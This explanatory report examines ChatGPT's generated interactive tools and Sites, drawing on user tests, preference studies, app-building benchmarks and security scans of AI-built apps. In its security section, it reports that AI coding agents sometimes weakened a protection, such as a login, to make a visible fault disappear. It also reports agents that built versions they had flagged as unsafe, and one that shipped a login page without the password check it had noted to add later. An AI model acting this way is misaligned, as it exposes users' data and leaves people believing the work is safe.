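The evidence is thinnest for apps that explain a subject. OpenAI's launch examples included interactive diagrams about how an economy works and about the central limit theorem, a result in statistics about why averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve. The user can change the values and watch the effect. None of the tests in the table includes a lesson like this, since a coffee recipe tells someone what to do rather than helping them understand a subject. A fair test would also have to check whether the reader learned anything, and an enthusiastic reviewer who already knows the subject can't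 establish that.

### How much one person's test can show

In each of these tests, one person chose the tasks, wrote the prompts and judged the results. Caddy repeated one request and Pathak had one tool rebuilt, but neither made the same tool many times to see how often it failed. The samples are therefore very small. Two of Pathak's four tools failed to do their jobs. If those four were a random sample of everything people might ask for, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 7% to 93%. Five playable games in a row don't establish a high success rate either, because a model that succeeded only 55% of the time would still manage that about once in 20 attempts.

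Some of the tasks also resembled OpenAI's launch examples, so they were not a random sample. Those examples included a bill splitter, a simple retro game and a trip with stops on a map, and the testers had good results with all three kinds of tool. The Formula 1 tracker and the coffee journal were not among the examples. OpenAI may have paid particular attention to its own examples in training, so the success rate could well be lower than these articles suggest for a request unlike any of them.

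A tester's plan and settings may also affect the results. A timer that fails with the free plan's model might work with the Plus plan's model. The "Simple" setting could make the feature look much weaker than it is. To separate these causes, a tester would have to send the same prompt from free and Plus accounts with the same settings.

The lack of arithmetic checks is more serious, because a reviewer can see a broken timer but not a slightly wrong total. Even Komando's sum covers only one position of the sliders. If the calculator counted parking once per job instead of once per day, its total would be right for a one-day job and wrong for a two-day job. A tester could find such errors by changing one slider at a time and comparing each new total with a separate calculation. Komando's figures may also follow the formula that ChatGPT printed, in which case they confirm that the tool applied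 the formula correctly but not that the formula was right.

The verdicts also depend on what each tester wanted, though the two agree about what the tools do. Pathak already used Claude for dashboards about a share portfolio and for a budgeting tool that needed regular changes, and wanted small apps to keep. Someone with that aim will see the loss of data as a basic failure, and the headline of Pathak's article calls the feature "not ready for prime time". Komando wanted to settle one question about one weekend, and mentioned the same limit as a caveat. Pathak suggests a more modest name, "Interactive Answers", which would fit Komando's use.

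Tests like these are better at showing that something can happen than how often it does. One working *Tetris* proves that ChatGPT can make a playable game in a conversation, and a failed timer proves that a tool can look finished and still lack a working part. A timer that worked half the time would fail twice in a row in one case out of four, so Pathak's two failures could be bad luck.

The findings about saved data are more reliable, even with only two testers. A fault such as a broken timer may appear in one attempt and not the next, but whether ChatGPT keeps a tool's data probably depends on how OpenAI designed the feature, and so is the same for most users. That could change for everyone if OpenAI adds storage, though the errors in individual tools would remain.

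Someone could quickly run a more systematic test by requesting the same bill splitter 20 times on a free account and 20 times on a paid one, entering the same awkward bill each time, and comparing the shares with a spreadsheet. Twenty correct results would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, while the single correct result that a typical review reports is compatible with a rate of up to 95%.

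## Experiments comparing generated interfaces with text and human-made pages

Each of the journalists' tests recorded one person's opinion of a few tools. Researchers have run larger comparisons, in which many people choose between two answers to the same question. None of these experiments used Intelligent UI. The two largest used a system from Google and a university prototype, which can both take a minute or more to make a page.

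### Google's comparison of five kinds of answer

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of answering the same prompt: a web page that Google's system generated, a page that a human developer made for the prompt, the top Google search result, a chatbot answer with headings and lists, and plain text. They had announced the system on 18 November 2025, as Google began adding it to the Gemini app and Google Search.

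The researchers drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They also chose 100 prompts themselves, mostly requests for information, such as how to teach a puppy basic tricks. Two people rated each pair of results, and could prefer either one or stay neutral. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the share of judgements favouring the generated page, and the second is the share favouring the alternative.

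| Alternative to the generated page | LMArena prompts | Information prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot answer | 82.8% to 13.9% | 90.5% to 6.5% |
| Plain text | 97.0% to 3.0% | 95.5% to 3.5% |
| Top search result | 90.0% to 6.7% | 73.5% to 19.0% |
| Human developer's page | 35.3% to 50.0% | 30.0% to 55.5% |

For the human-made pages, Google hired 18 freelance developers and paid them $100 to $130 a page, each of which took about three to five hours. The developers could use AI tools, so some of the "human" pages were partly made by AI. Leviathan and colleagues conclude that their system matches or beats the experts in half of cases. This is true of the LMArena prompts if neutral judgements count in the system's favour. Counted the same way, the figure for the information prompts is 44.5%.

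The results depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, 29% of the outputs for LMArena prompts had errors, and with the smaller Flash-Lite version 60% did. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 the rate was 0%, but the paper still lists occasional faults in the pages' code as a limitation.

### How preference rating works

In pairwise preference rating, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. How researchers then add up these choices affects the result.

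Suppose three people compare a generated trip planner with a text itinerary. Two slightly prefer the planner, and the third strongly prefers the text. If the researchers count each judgement, the planner wins by 67% to 33%. If they use majority voting, the planner wins that prompt. If all 100 prompts in a study split this way, majority voting would give the planners a 100% win rate, even though a third of the judgements favoured text. Neither method records how strongly people preferred one version over the other.

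Google also converts its results into Elo scores. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two scores predicts how often each side wins. On the LMArena prompts, the generated pages scored 1736.2 and the ordinary chatbot answers 1437.7. On the usual chess scale, that gap of 298.5 points predicts that the generated pages win about 85% of the time, counting a neutral judgement as half a win. The raters' actual choices come to about 84%, so the Elo scores summarize the same preferences and add no information about quality.

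A high preference rate does not show that the content is correct. For example, one of Google's prompts was "is 897 prime?", and the correct answer is no, because 897 is 3 × 299. A page with an animated number grid and the wrong answer could look much better than one line of correct text, and a rater who didn't do the division would have no reason to mark the page down. Google instructed an early version of the system to check facts with web searches, but the preference rates don't measure how well it did so.

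A preference also doesn't show that the user finished sooner. Google showed raters pages it had made in advance, so they didn't experience the wait, which is often a minute or two. Displaying the page as it is generated cuts the wait by about half. If a page took 90 seconds to generate and 15 seconds to use, while a text answer took 5 seconds to arrive and 40 seconds to read, the person with the text would finish in 45 seconds and the person with the page in 105. A rater comparing the two finished answers would notice only that the page was quicker to use.

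### When people ask their own questions

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 428 raters, all regular chatbot users in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 write 100 requests in ten subject areas. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided the winner.

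Their system, which also runs on Claude 3.7, first plans the interface and then writes several versions. A language model scores these and the system improves the best one, for up to five rounds, which can add several minutes. The interfaces beat text answers from the same Claude model by 84% to 12%, and this 72-point gap is the "72% improvement" in the paper's abstract. They beat text from OpenAI's GPT-4o by a smaller margin, 69% to 30%, so part of the advantage depended on how good the text was.

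The raters also judged seven qualities. The interfaces beat GPT-4o by 80% to 13% on looks but by only 54% to 41% on task efficiency. The efficiency result reflects raters' opinions about which answer would take less effort, because Chen and colleagues did not time anyone completing a task. Preferences also varied by subject. Raters chose the interface for 93.8% of requests about data analysis and visualization, and for 50.0% of those about advanced AI and machine learning, where the researchers think a linear explanation still works well.

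In a further experiment, 76 people each supplied five questions of the kind they normally ask a chatbot, then compared a text answer and an interface for each. Participants preferred the interface in 50.8% of the 380 comparisons and the text in 41.1%, with the rest tied. The interface's lead was much smaller than in the main experiment. The questions were more typical of everyday use and included personal and emotional ones, and people judged answers to their own requests. But the researchers also switched to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for both kinds of answer, which may explain part of the smaller lead.

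Excluding ties, the interface won about 193 of 349 comparisons, or 55%. A 95% confidence interval that treats the comparisons as independent runs from about 50% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger, because each person supplied five comparisons and some people had consistent tastes. About 30% of participants preferred the interface at least four times out of five, while 18% preferred text that often. The experiment gives only weak evidence that people prefer interfaces for their everyday questions, but it does show that a sizeable minority prefer text most of the time.

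### Time and effort

An interface can reduce the number of messages when a task requires several details from the user. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to change a flight may have to answer separate questions about the date, the time and the class. A generated form can show the available flights and collect all these details at once.

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026), from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Microsoft Research and the BIRD Team, measured this saving in a survey of reviewers who compared text with generated interfaces. The interfaces cut the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. Fewer exchanges may not save time, though. If each exchange takes 15 seconds, avoiding 2.2 of them saves 33 seconds, so a system that needs a minute to draw the form would be slower overall.

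In a user study described in *Software as Content* (2026), generated interfaces reduced task completion time and mental demand compared with text alone. However, they could be less effective than text when options for clarifying a request were limited. A person can type that they want to fly "on Friday, or Saturday if it's much cheaper", but can't enter that in a form with a single date field.

### Testing whether the buttons work

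Software can test generated apps more thoroughly than a rater who looks at each page for a minute, but some benchmarks judge only the code or a picture of the first screen. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that such tests may give credit for functions that a user cannot reach. An app might contain correct code for deleting an entry but no button that runs it.

#### Small apps on a single page

*MiniAppBench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the test most similar to an ordinary request in ChatGPT. It has 500 tasks, including games, science simulations and practical tools. The researchers took 77 of them from real users' requests and had language models write the rest as variations on such requests. For each task, the model under test writes one self-contained web page. An AI agent reads the code and tries out the page in a browser by clicking and typing.

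The agent scores each app between 0 and 1 on how well it meets the user's aim, its structure, and its behaviour in use. An app passes only if all three scores are at least 0.8. An app about gravity scored 0.9 for both aim and structure, but it failed because it scored 0.3 for behaviour. Its apple moved in ways that broke the laws of physics and disappeared after repeated clicks. Another app, meant to simulate a week of choices, ended after five days.

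Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's verdicts agreed with those of four human experts on 91% to 95% of apps, depending on which model had made the apps. In a separate check, the agent's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 66.5% when it could not operate the apps.

In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate, 45.5%, and averaged almost three minutes per app. Zhang and colleagues later published scores of 56.6% for GPT-5.4, 61.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.8% for GLM-5, an open-weight model. GPT-5.4 passed 82% of the easy tasks but 35% of the hard ones. These scores date from early 2026 and don't include GPT-6.

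Two other benchmarks separate appearance from function. HTMLBench, described in *HTMLCure* (2026), has 400 tasks and uses fixed scripts instead of an agent. A script might type a number, press a button and check that the result changes. *WebWorld* (2026) reports the pass rate on HTMLBench's 6,000 scripted checks alongside the total score, because the total includes points for visual design and could rise when an app only looks better. In *I-WebGenBench* (2026), which covers 201 scientific web apps, models reliably produced interfaces that ran and looked complete, but often failed to make them respond coherently.

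#### Larger apps with accounts and databases

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) provides the newest of these scores and the only ones for the GPT-6 models. The model must build a whole web application, with features such as user accounts, a database and payments, from a description of less than a page. It can work for up to five hours and use development tools. An AI agent then runs 20 to 60 tests on each app, such as signing up and posting a message.

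Each test consists of several steps, and the app passes it if at least 90% of the steps succeed. The app's score is the percentage of tests it passes, and the model's score is the average over all apps. On 11 November 2026 the results included:

| Model | Score | Average time per app | Average cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (highest score) | 93.8% | 41 minutes | $22.13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 39 minutes | $38.51 |
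| GPT-6 Sol | 87.8% | 39 minutes | $26.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.7% | 37 minutes | $1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 83 minutes | $17.75 |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the GPT-6 models shows fast progress. Sol's 87.8% reflects the share of tests passed, not the share of apps that work perfectly. An app that passes 35 of its 40 tests scores 87.5%, and the five failures might concern rare situations or something every user needs, such as logging in. Vals AI notes that no model consistently delivers apps that pass every test.

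*When Interfaces Speak* uses a stricter measure for interfaces that carry out a task. A simulated user fills in the generated form, and the attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 46.7% of the tasks, while a far smaller model that the researchers trained for this purpose reached 58.0%. A form with working buttons can still change the wrong flight booking if the system finds the wrong records, asks for the wrong details or uses the answers incorrectly.

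### Whether people learn more

*From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026) compared a chatbot that gave learners interactive support with one that gave non-interactive support. Learners averaged 80.0% on the quiz with the interactive version and 77.5% with the other. The difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. To detect an effect that small reliably, an experiment would need about 350 people in each of two separate groups.

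The participants strongly preferred the interactive version to a standard chatbot, with an average rating of 5.75 on a seven-point preference scale. So people can strongly prefer an interface even when it improves their learning only a little, or possibly not at all.

In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education*, Kovshov, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system in which a teacher requests a teaching simulation and Gemini plans, writes and corrects it. After a single prompt, 3.5% of the simulations passed all the system's checks, even though the system had already approved the plan and the learning goals. After ten rounds of corrections, 69.3% passed. The faults included readouts that hid part of the simulation and goals that the learner could not reach.

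For 40 requests, teachers of the relevant subjects then rated simulations that had passed the checks and accepted 86% of them. Physics and chemistry did best, and biology did worst. Kovshov and colleagues attribute biology's result to topics that involve more memorization and fewer equations for a student to experiment with. No students took a test. Google is now starting a pilot in schools.

The researchers also cite earlier findings that learners gain little from exploring a simulation without guidance, so their system adds hints, worked solutions and gradually harder goals. A chatbot that answers a question about compound interest with three sliders and a graph gives the learner something to explore, but not necessarily any guidance. *Evaluating Interactivity* (2026) raises the more basic concern that developers of AI-generated learning materials tend to assume the interactive parts work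 and have few ways to check.

### Whether a polished interface makes people trust wrong figures

People seem to find generated interfaces more credible. When Chen and colleagues' raters explained their choices, about 3% of the comments concerned credibility and professionalism, and 86.5% of these favoured the interface. For a question about how to do market research, raters called the interface more professional even though its content was similar to the text answer's. The researchers attribute the difference to presentation and warn that a polished, tool-like appearance could make users overconfident in wrong information.

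This is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that people believe wrong figures more readily. To test that, researchers would have to put the same error into both formats and count how many people noticed, which neither Google nor Chen and colleagues did. For example, one group might get a savings calculator that shows $220,000 instead of the correct $200,900, while another reads the same wrong total in a sentence.

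Either result is possible. The calculator might look more authoritative, but it also gives people a way to catch the mistake. Someone who sets the interest rate to 0% should see exactly the $72,000 they paid in, and any other number would reveal a fault. Users can't run this check on a sentence, but it's unclear how many would think to run it on the calculator.

### How far the results apply to ChatGPT

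GPT-6 is newer than any of the models in the preference studies, and it probably makes better interfaces and writes better text. Chen and colleagues' margin shrank when the rival text came from a different model, so Google's 83% or 90% may not hold for a choice between two answers from GPT-6.

The systems in both preference studies also write complete web pages, whereas Intelligent UI uses a component library. ChatGPT's tools may therefore look less striking. Appearance gave Chen and colleagues' interfaces their largest lead over GPT-4o. None of these experiments compared the two methods.

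Both systems made an interface for every prompt, even those that a sentence would have answered. Chen and colleagues list this as a weakness and suggest having a model decide when interaction is useful. ChatGPT already does this, so if it decides well, its users should see fewer pointless interfaces than the raters did.

ChatGPT has the advantage of being faster than both systems, as Pathak's bill splitter appeared in a couple of seconds. But the slower systems used some of their time to find and correct faults, which greatly improved the results. When Chen and colleagues removed the rounds of improvement and the scoring criteria tailored to each request, raters preferred the full system to the reduced version by 78% to 17%. A tool that appears in two seconds has probably had little or no such checking, although far fewer things can go wrong in a bill splitter than in a physics lesson.

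Vibe Code Bench tested Sol and Luna, the models that ChatGPT uses, but under very different conditions. They worked for more than half an hour on each app and could test it before submitting it. In the Chat tab they build much simpler apps in far less time, so their error rates there could be higher or lower. The six-point gap between their scores is more relevant. If it also exists in the Chat tab, people on the Free and Go plans, which use Luna, will get somewhat less reliable tools than Plus subscribers.

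## Security and upkeep of apps published by people who do not code

A bill splitter in a chat has one user, and ChatGPT doesn't keep that person's entries after the session. Suppose the secretary of a hiking club wants a more lasting app where 40 members can sign up for walks and leave an emergency contact. The app needs a database to store entries between visits, a way to tell members apart, and rules about who may see what. Someone also has to repair it when something it relies on changes. The secretary may not know about any of this, because a sign-up page looks the same with or without those rules.

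### Making and sharing a ChatGPT Site

With OpenAI's ChatGPT Sites, the secretary would describe such an app in Work or Codex and ask for changes until it was right. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, ChatGPT first shows a private preview, and deploying the Site gives it a web address. At first, only the owner and, in an organization's workspace, the administrators can open it.

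The owner then chooses who else can visit. Invited people have to sign in with a ChatGPT account, which is awkward for a club whose members don't all have one. If the secretary makes the Site public so that every member can reach it, OpenAI's sharing settings no longer keep strangers out, and the Site needs its own sign-in feature.

Sites requires a Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise plan, and in Enterprise workspaces nobody can publish to the whole internet until an administrator allows it. Building and editing count against the plan's Codex allowance, while Plus and Pro currently include hosting. Each Site's database can hold 10 GB, enough for five million club entries if each took up 2 kilobytes.

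OpenAI and its outside hosting providers store the data. For people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* (2026) makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for processing the data but lets it transfer the data abroad under approved legal safeguards. The addendum doesn't guarantee that a club's records will stay in one country. OpenAI promises to take reasonable security measures and to tell the owner without undue delay if it learns of a breach.

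Most other duties fall on the person who made the Site. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) hold makers "solely responsible" for their Sites, including any login feature, and state that OpenAI doesn't review or approve them. The maker is also the data controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use people's personal data. The secretary would therefore have to follow privacy law, including the European Union's GDPR where it applies. If the emergency form asked about allergies, the law might also require members' explicit consent. OpenAI bans some data, such as health records covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, and allows card payments only through an outside payment company.

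### The rule missing from the club's database

An access rule tells the database who may read or change a record. The club's emergency contacts might be in a table with 40 rows, one for each member, and a column showing whose row it is. The rule could then let members read only their own row. Controlling access to individual rows like this is called row-level security. If ChatGPT leaves the rule out, anyone with the app's address may be able to get all 40 contacts.

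Even with a sign-in page, an app needs a rule in the database, or in the server in front of it, that rejects improper requests. The page runs on the visitor's device and requests records from the database. It might display only one member's contact details even though the database would release everyone's.

The club needs more than one rule, because people have different jobs and the records differ in how private they are. For example:

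| Person | Emergency contacts | Sign-ups for walks |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor who hasn't signed in | No access | No access |
| Member | Read and change their own | Read all; add or remove their own |
| Walk leader | Also read those of people on their walk | Also remove people from their walk |
| Secretary | Read and change all | Read and change all |

ChatGPT can't tell what information to hide from a request for "a sign-up app for my hiking club". A club might want to hide the sign-ups, for example, because they show when members will be away from home.

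### Flaws in published apps

In 2025, missing access rules became a known problem in apps made with Lovable. According to an official record reproduced in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page by the security company Intruder, weak row-level security in some of these apps let strangers read or change database tables until at least 15 April 2025. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10 in the record, which also includes Lovable's objection that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data. Intruder also quotes a social media post reporting that a 2025 scan found 170 exposed databases among 1,645 Lovable apps, or about one in ten.

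The most thorough study since then is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026). The researchers searched GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, for projects made with Lovable or Anthropic's Claude Code. They kept those in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, then chose 200 at random from the 984 web apps that were online. AI agents looked for flaws, and two of the researchers checked each reported flaw in the code and on the live website.

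The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and 1,186 flaws in total. They rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical. In 64% of the apps, someone could read or change things they shouldn't have been able to. One app, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information. The 15 smallest apps had about two flaws each, compared with nearly six across the whole sample, but they had more flaws per line of code.

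Because the sample was random, 91% is a good estimate for apps of this kind, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. But every app in the study had public code, and people who publish their code may differ from non-coders who don't know where their code is. The figure also doesn't distinguish an app with one minor flaw from one that leaks all its data.

Security companies have scanned many more apps in less depth. They sell protection against the problems they report, so their figures warrant some caution. In May, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported a search by RedAccess. In September, Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) covered UpGuard's scan of websites that store data with Supabase, a database service often used with AI app builders. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a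 sales page for another scanning service, describes how UpGuard chose the sites. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) summarizes a November report by the Hamburg firm Crissy Field, produced with the newspaper Handelsblatt.

| Company | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| RedAccess | 380,000 public apps and other files made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | About 5,000 with sensitive company data |
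| UpGuard | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 16,326 databases readable without a login, 9,104 of them with personal data |
| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase, from 159,041 in a web archive | 24,664 sent records without a login, 7,403 of them including email addresses |

Crissy Field's largest number covers 71% of the apps it inspected, but many of those apps may have been working as intended, since a restaurant wants strangers to read its menu and a hiking club may want them to see its calendar. The 7,403 apps (21%) that sent email addresses are a better guide to harm, although some of the addresses may have been public business contacts. The exposed records also included more than 200,000 chat messages and over 80,000 profiles from a forum, and their exposure is harder to explain as intentional.

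These scans can also miss flaws. They looked for data that anyone could read without signing in, so an app that let any signed-in member read every other member's emergency contacts could pass.

RedAccess's figures are the hardest to interpret. It found apps through search engines, according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, so they were not a random sample. Accounts of the results also differ. Futurism's *Open Door Policy*, citing Wired, describes 5,000 apps with almost no security, about 2,000 (40%) of which exposed sensitive data. Axios reports that about 5,000 had sensitive company data. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but Axios reporters confirmed several cases themselves, including a shipping company's app that listed expected vessels.

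The Lovable figures don't show whether its apps have become safer either, because the two scans counted different things. The 2025 scan found exposed databases in 10% of the apps it examined. Crissy Field found email addresses in 21% of the apps it inspected, but only 5% of all Lovable projects in its data.

Some flaws let strangers change data as well as read it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had such a flaw. Its founder used AI to write all the code. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* ("AI mass-produces apps, and lays mines too") (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and edit the site's database. The database contained 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. A stranger could have posted as any agent on the site. In the hiking club's app, a similar flaw would let someone replace an emergency phone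 number with a wrong one.

### Where the flaws come from

Deng and colleagues found that 55.5% of the flaws in the GitHub apps broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned. The rest had several causes, including temporary shortcuts that nobody replaced. In one app, the AI had left a note to add a password check later, but the published login page still had none. Another 8.4% of the flaws appeared when the AI fixed a visible fault by weakening a protection, such as a login that was blocking the user.

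An app that lacks a security rule often works perfectly for the person testing it. The secretary signs in, adds a contact and sees it on the screen. A missing rule can even make the app seem to work better, because the database never rejects a request. Repeatedly testing the visible features may therefore make the secretary more confident in the app without making it safer.

### Whether safeguards reduce the flaws

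Companies that make app builders can add automatic checks, safer default settings and ready-made accounts. Their public replies to the scans have mostly been about responsibility and fairness. According to Index.vn's *Vibe coding crisis about 5000 AI generated apps expose data online*, a secondhand account of the Wired story, three of the four companies in RedAccess's search objected that RedAccess had given them too little data or time to respond, but didn't deny that the apps were public. The fourth, Netlify, didn't reply.

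The best evidence about checks comes from an experiment by Deng and colleagues. For 70 of the flaws they had found, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an AI agent to build the same feature again. They tried eight setups, three times each, and counted how often the flaw returned.

| Setup | Flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Same, with a set of security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
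| Same, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Longer request with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Short request to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

A builder could include the security instructions automatically, so this result supports the companies' case for built-in checks. But halving the rate may leave many unsafe apps. If an app had six separate chances for such a mistake, each with an 11% risk, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 50%, compared with about 83% at a 25.7% risk. The experiment also used models older than GPT-6 and didn't count any new flaws that the agents introduced.

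Asking for security seems to help too. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had an AI agent build six apps twice from the same description, adding a list of security requirements the second time. The ordinary versions had 51 confirmed flaws, some of high or critical severity. The versions built with the requirements had 24, none of high or critical severity. All six apps improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain with so few apps.

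This is consistent with the poor result for detailed technical instructions in the other experiment. Those instructions described how to build a feature but left out the relevant security rule, and Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them too literally. A person who can't code should therefore say who may see and change the data, and leave the technical method to the AI.

Safer defaults should prevent some errors, though none of these studies measured their effect. RedAccess's researchers found that some builders made apps public unless the user changed a setting, whereas new ChatGPT Sites are private by default. Supabase has also changed its defaults. Since 30 October 2026, according to Abbi Labs, apps can reach new Supabase tables through its standard data connection only if the owner permits it. Existing tables keep their old access. UpGuard and Crissy Field both collected their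 data before the change, so repeating their scans on newer apps would be a good test of it.

Hosted accounts, such as "Sign in with ChatGPT", save the maker from storing and checking passwords. This could prevent some failures, since just over half of the apps in Deng and colleagues' sample had a flaw in how they identified users. But an account only establishes who someone is, so the hiking club's database would still need a rule to stop one member from reading another's emergency contact.

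None of the scans gives a failure rate for ChatGPT Sites. Sites are private by default, which should prevent the simplest kind of exposure, but a public Site with a missing rule could have the same flaw as a Lovable app.

### How to ask for an access rule and check it

The club's secretary can ask for the rule in ordinary language:

"Only signed-in members may use this app. Each member may read and change only their own emergency contact. Walk leaders may also read the contacts of people on their own walks. Enforce this in the database or on the server as well as on the page. Then list every kind of record and who can read, add, change or delete it."

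The list at the end lets someone who can't read code check the result against what the club wants. If it shows that "all users" can read emergency contacts, the secretary can catch the mistake before any member enters a phone number.

The next step is to try the app with invented entries and two test accounts, each for a different imaginary member. Neither account should show the other's contact, and a visitor who hasn't signed in should see nothing. OpenAI recommends a similar check with a second account before sharing a Site. It also suggests reloading the page after adding an entry to see whether the Site saved it.

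This test can reveal a missing rule but can't prove that the rule exists, because the page may hide records that the database would still release. The secretary can ask ChatGPT to write automatic tests that request records as each kind of user and confirm that the server refuses improper requests. But ChatGPT may make the same mistake in the tests that it made in the app. Andročec found the most serious flaw in the twelve apps only through manual testing, so it is worth having someone experienced also check an app that stores phone numbers and addresses.

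The secretary should also read any warnings ChatGPT gives while building the app. In about a fifth of the cases where a flaw returned in Deng and colleagues' experiment, the agent had noted the risk but built the unsafe version anyway, often adding a comment or recommendation.

The club could also collect less data. If walk leaders already have the emergency contacts on paper, the app needs only names and dates, and a missing rule would do much less harm.

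### Keeping a published app working

Each new feature can reopen a security problem. About 9% of the flaws in the GitHub apps came from protections the AI had added in one place but not in others. In one case, it put a check on a new part of the app but left 11 older functions without it. If the hiking club adds a photo page, the secretary should try it out and also repeat the tests on the emergency contacts.

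An app can also break when its owner has changed nothing, because it depends on other companies' services and on ready-made code that needs security updates. For example, under Supabase's new default, a feature may not work if the app adds a table without granting access to it, even though the same steps worked in September. An AI agent can probably fix this quickly, but someone first has to notice the fault and report it.

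Restoring an earlier version may not repair a Site, because OpenAI restores the code but not the database. Suppose ChatGPT moves all the phone numbers from a column called "phone" to one called "mobile", and the new version has a fault. If the secretary restores the old version, it won't show the numbers, because it still reads them from "phone". Publishing can also change the database and then fail, leaving the old Site with altered data. Downloading a copy of the records before a major update is therefore safer, and the secretary can ask for an export button when first making the app.

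When a club secretary who runs a Site leaves, someone else has to take it over. An owner can transfer a Site to another member of the same ChatGPT workspace, but a secretary with a personal Plus account may not share a workspace with anyone. Anyone invited to edit a Site can look through its whole database, so OpenAI's *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites* advises inviting only people the owner trusts with the live data.

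### Which risks apply to a tool in a chat

Most of these problems don't affect a generated tool that keeps nothing after its session ends. A bill splitter, for example, has no database of other people's records for a missing access rule to expose. Using it doesn't make someone a data controller, and nobody has to maintain it, because ChatGPT can make another one next time.

The chat used to build an app can contain private information, such as the salary and debts someone includes when asking for a budget calculator. On the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI may use conversations to train its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Figures typed only into the calculator may stay on the user's device if it does its calculations there.

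The tool can also give a wrong answer. If a savings calculator has a faulty formula, publishing it as a Site could mislead every visitor instead of one person in a chat. If the Site also saved visitors' figures, it would need access rules and upkeep like any other published app.

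## Whether generated tools replace apps and websites

OpenAI's long-term aim is for software to change its form to suit each person and task. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Just Turned AI Answers Into Tools*, quotes the company: "Instead of people adapting to software, software will adapt to people." If that happens, people may install fewer apps and visit fewer websites. However, most available data on app use predates Intelligent UI, which began in October 2026.

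### Why generated tools might replace apps

App makers design one product for many people. A holiday budget app might have 12 spending categories when a family needs only four, and still lack the one they want for the dog's kennel. With a generated tool, the family can name the categories in the request. Few people would have paid a programmer to build one for a single holiday. In *聊天框的终结，OpenAI向12亿用户下放GPT-6* ("The end of the chat box"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Yan Bin, a research director at the consultancy Gartner, expects ordinary users to get custom software more easily, including for jobs that used to cost too much.

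A generated tool also saves the user from finding, installing and perhaps paying for an app. *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026), by the small app maker Obelisk Club, covers 178,637 apps that appeared in Apple's charts between 9 October and 6 November. Of the free apps, 26.7% sell subscriptions or other purchases. In one- and two-star reviews, the most common complaint was about subscriptions and prices (12.7%), and another 10% concerned logins and accounts. Someone already signed in to ChatGPT can get a bill splitter with no extra charge or account. Pathak considered it a viable alternative for people who don't want to use Apple Cash or apps full of ads.

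OpenAI may also remove the current limit on saving data, since it already stores data for Sites and could probably do the same for tools in the chat. The case that generated tools will replace apps and websites over the next few years is therefore stronger than the case that they can do so now.

### Why people might keep their apps

Pathak thinks an app's usefulness depends heavily on memory and reliability, and that Intelligent UI is not close to replacing even mini apps. Pathak would rather keep coffee notes in a dedicated app such as BrewLog. Such records become more valuable as they accumulate, so a runner with three years of times in one app has a reason to keep using it, even if ChatGPT can make a better-looking chart.

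Apps also have their own permissions and data. With the phone owner's permission, an app can count steps in the background or send an alert when a train is late. A banking app can show a balance and make a payment because the bank controls the account. ChatGPT could draw a similar screen, but the payment button would do nothing unless the bank let ChatGPT connect to its systems. If the bank did, customers might stop opening its app, but they would still depend on the bank for the service behind it.

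Updates give published apps less of an advantage than it may seem. According to Obelisk Club, 20.3% of the apps in the charts had gone at least a year without an update, and 9.8% more than three years. Apps outside the charts are probably less well maintained. But an app can show new information without a new version. A Formula 1 app last revised in 2024 can still show Sunday's results if it fetches them from a server, which Pathak's generated version could not do.

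Generated tools also compete with features already on people's phones. Pathak notes that Apple's Siri can split a bill from a photo and let each person pay for what they ordered. That could be easier than typing the prices into a generated bill splitter.

### How many people make their own tools

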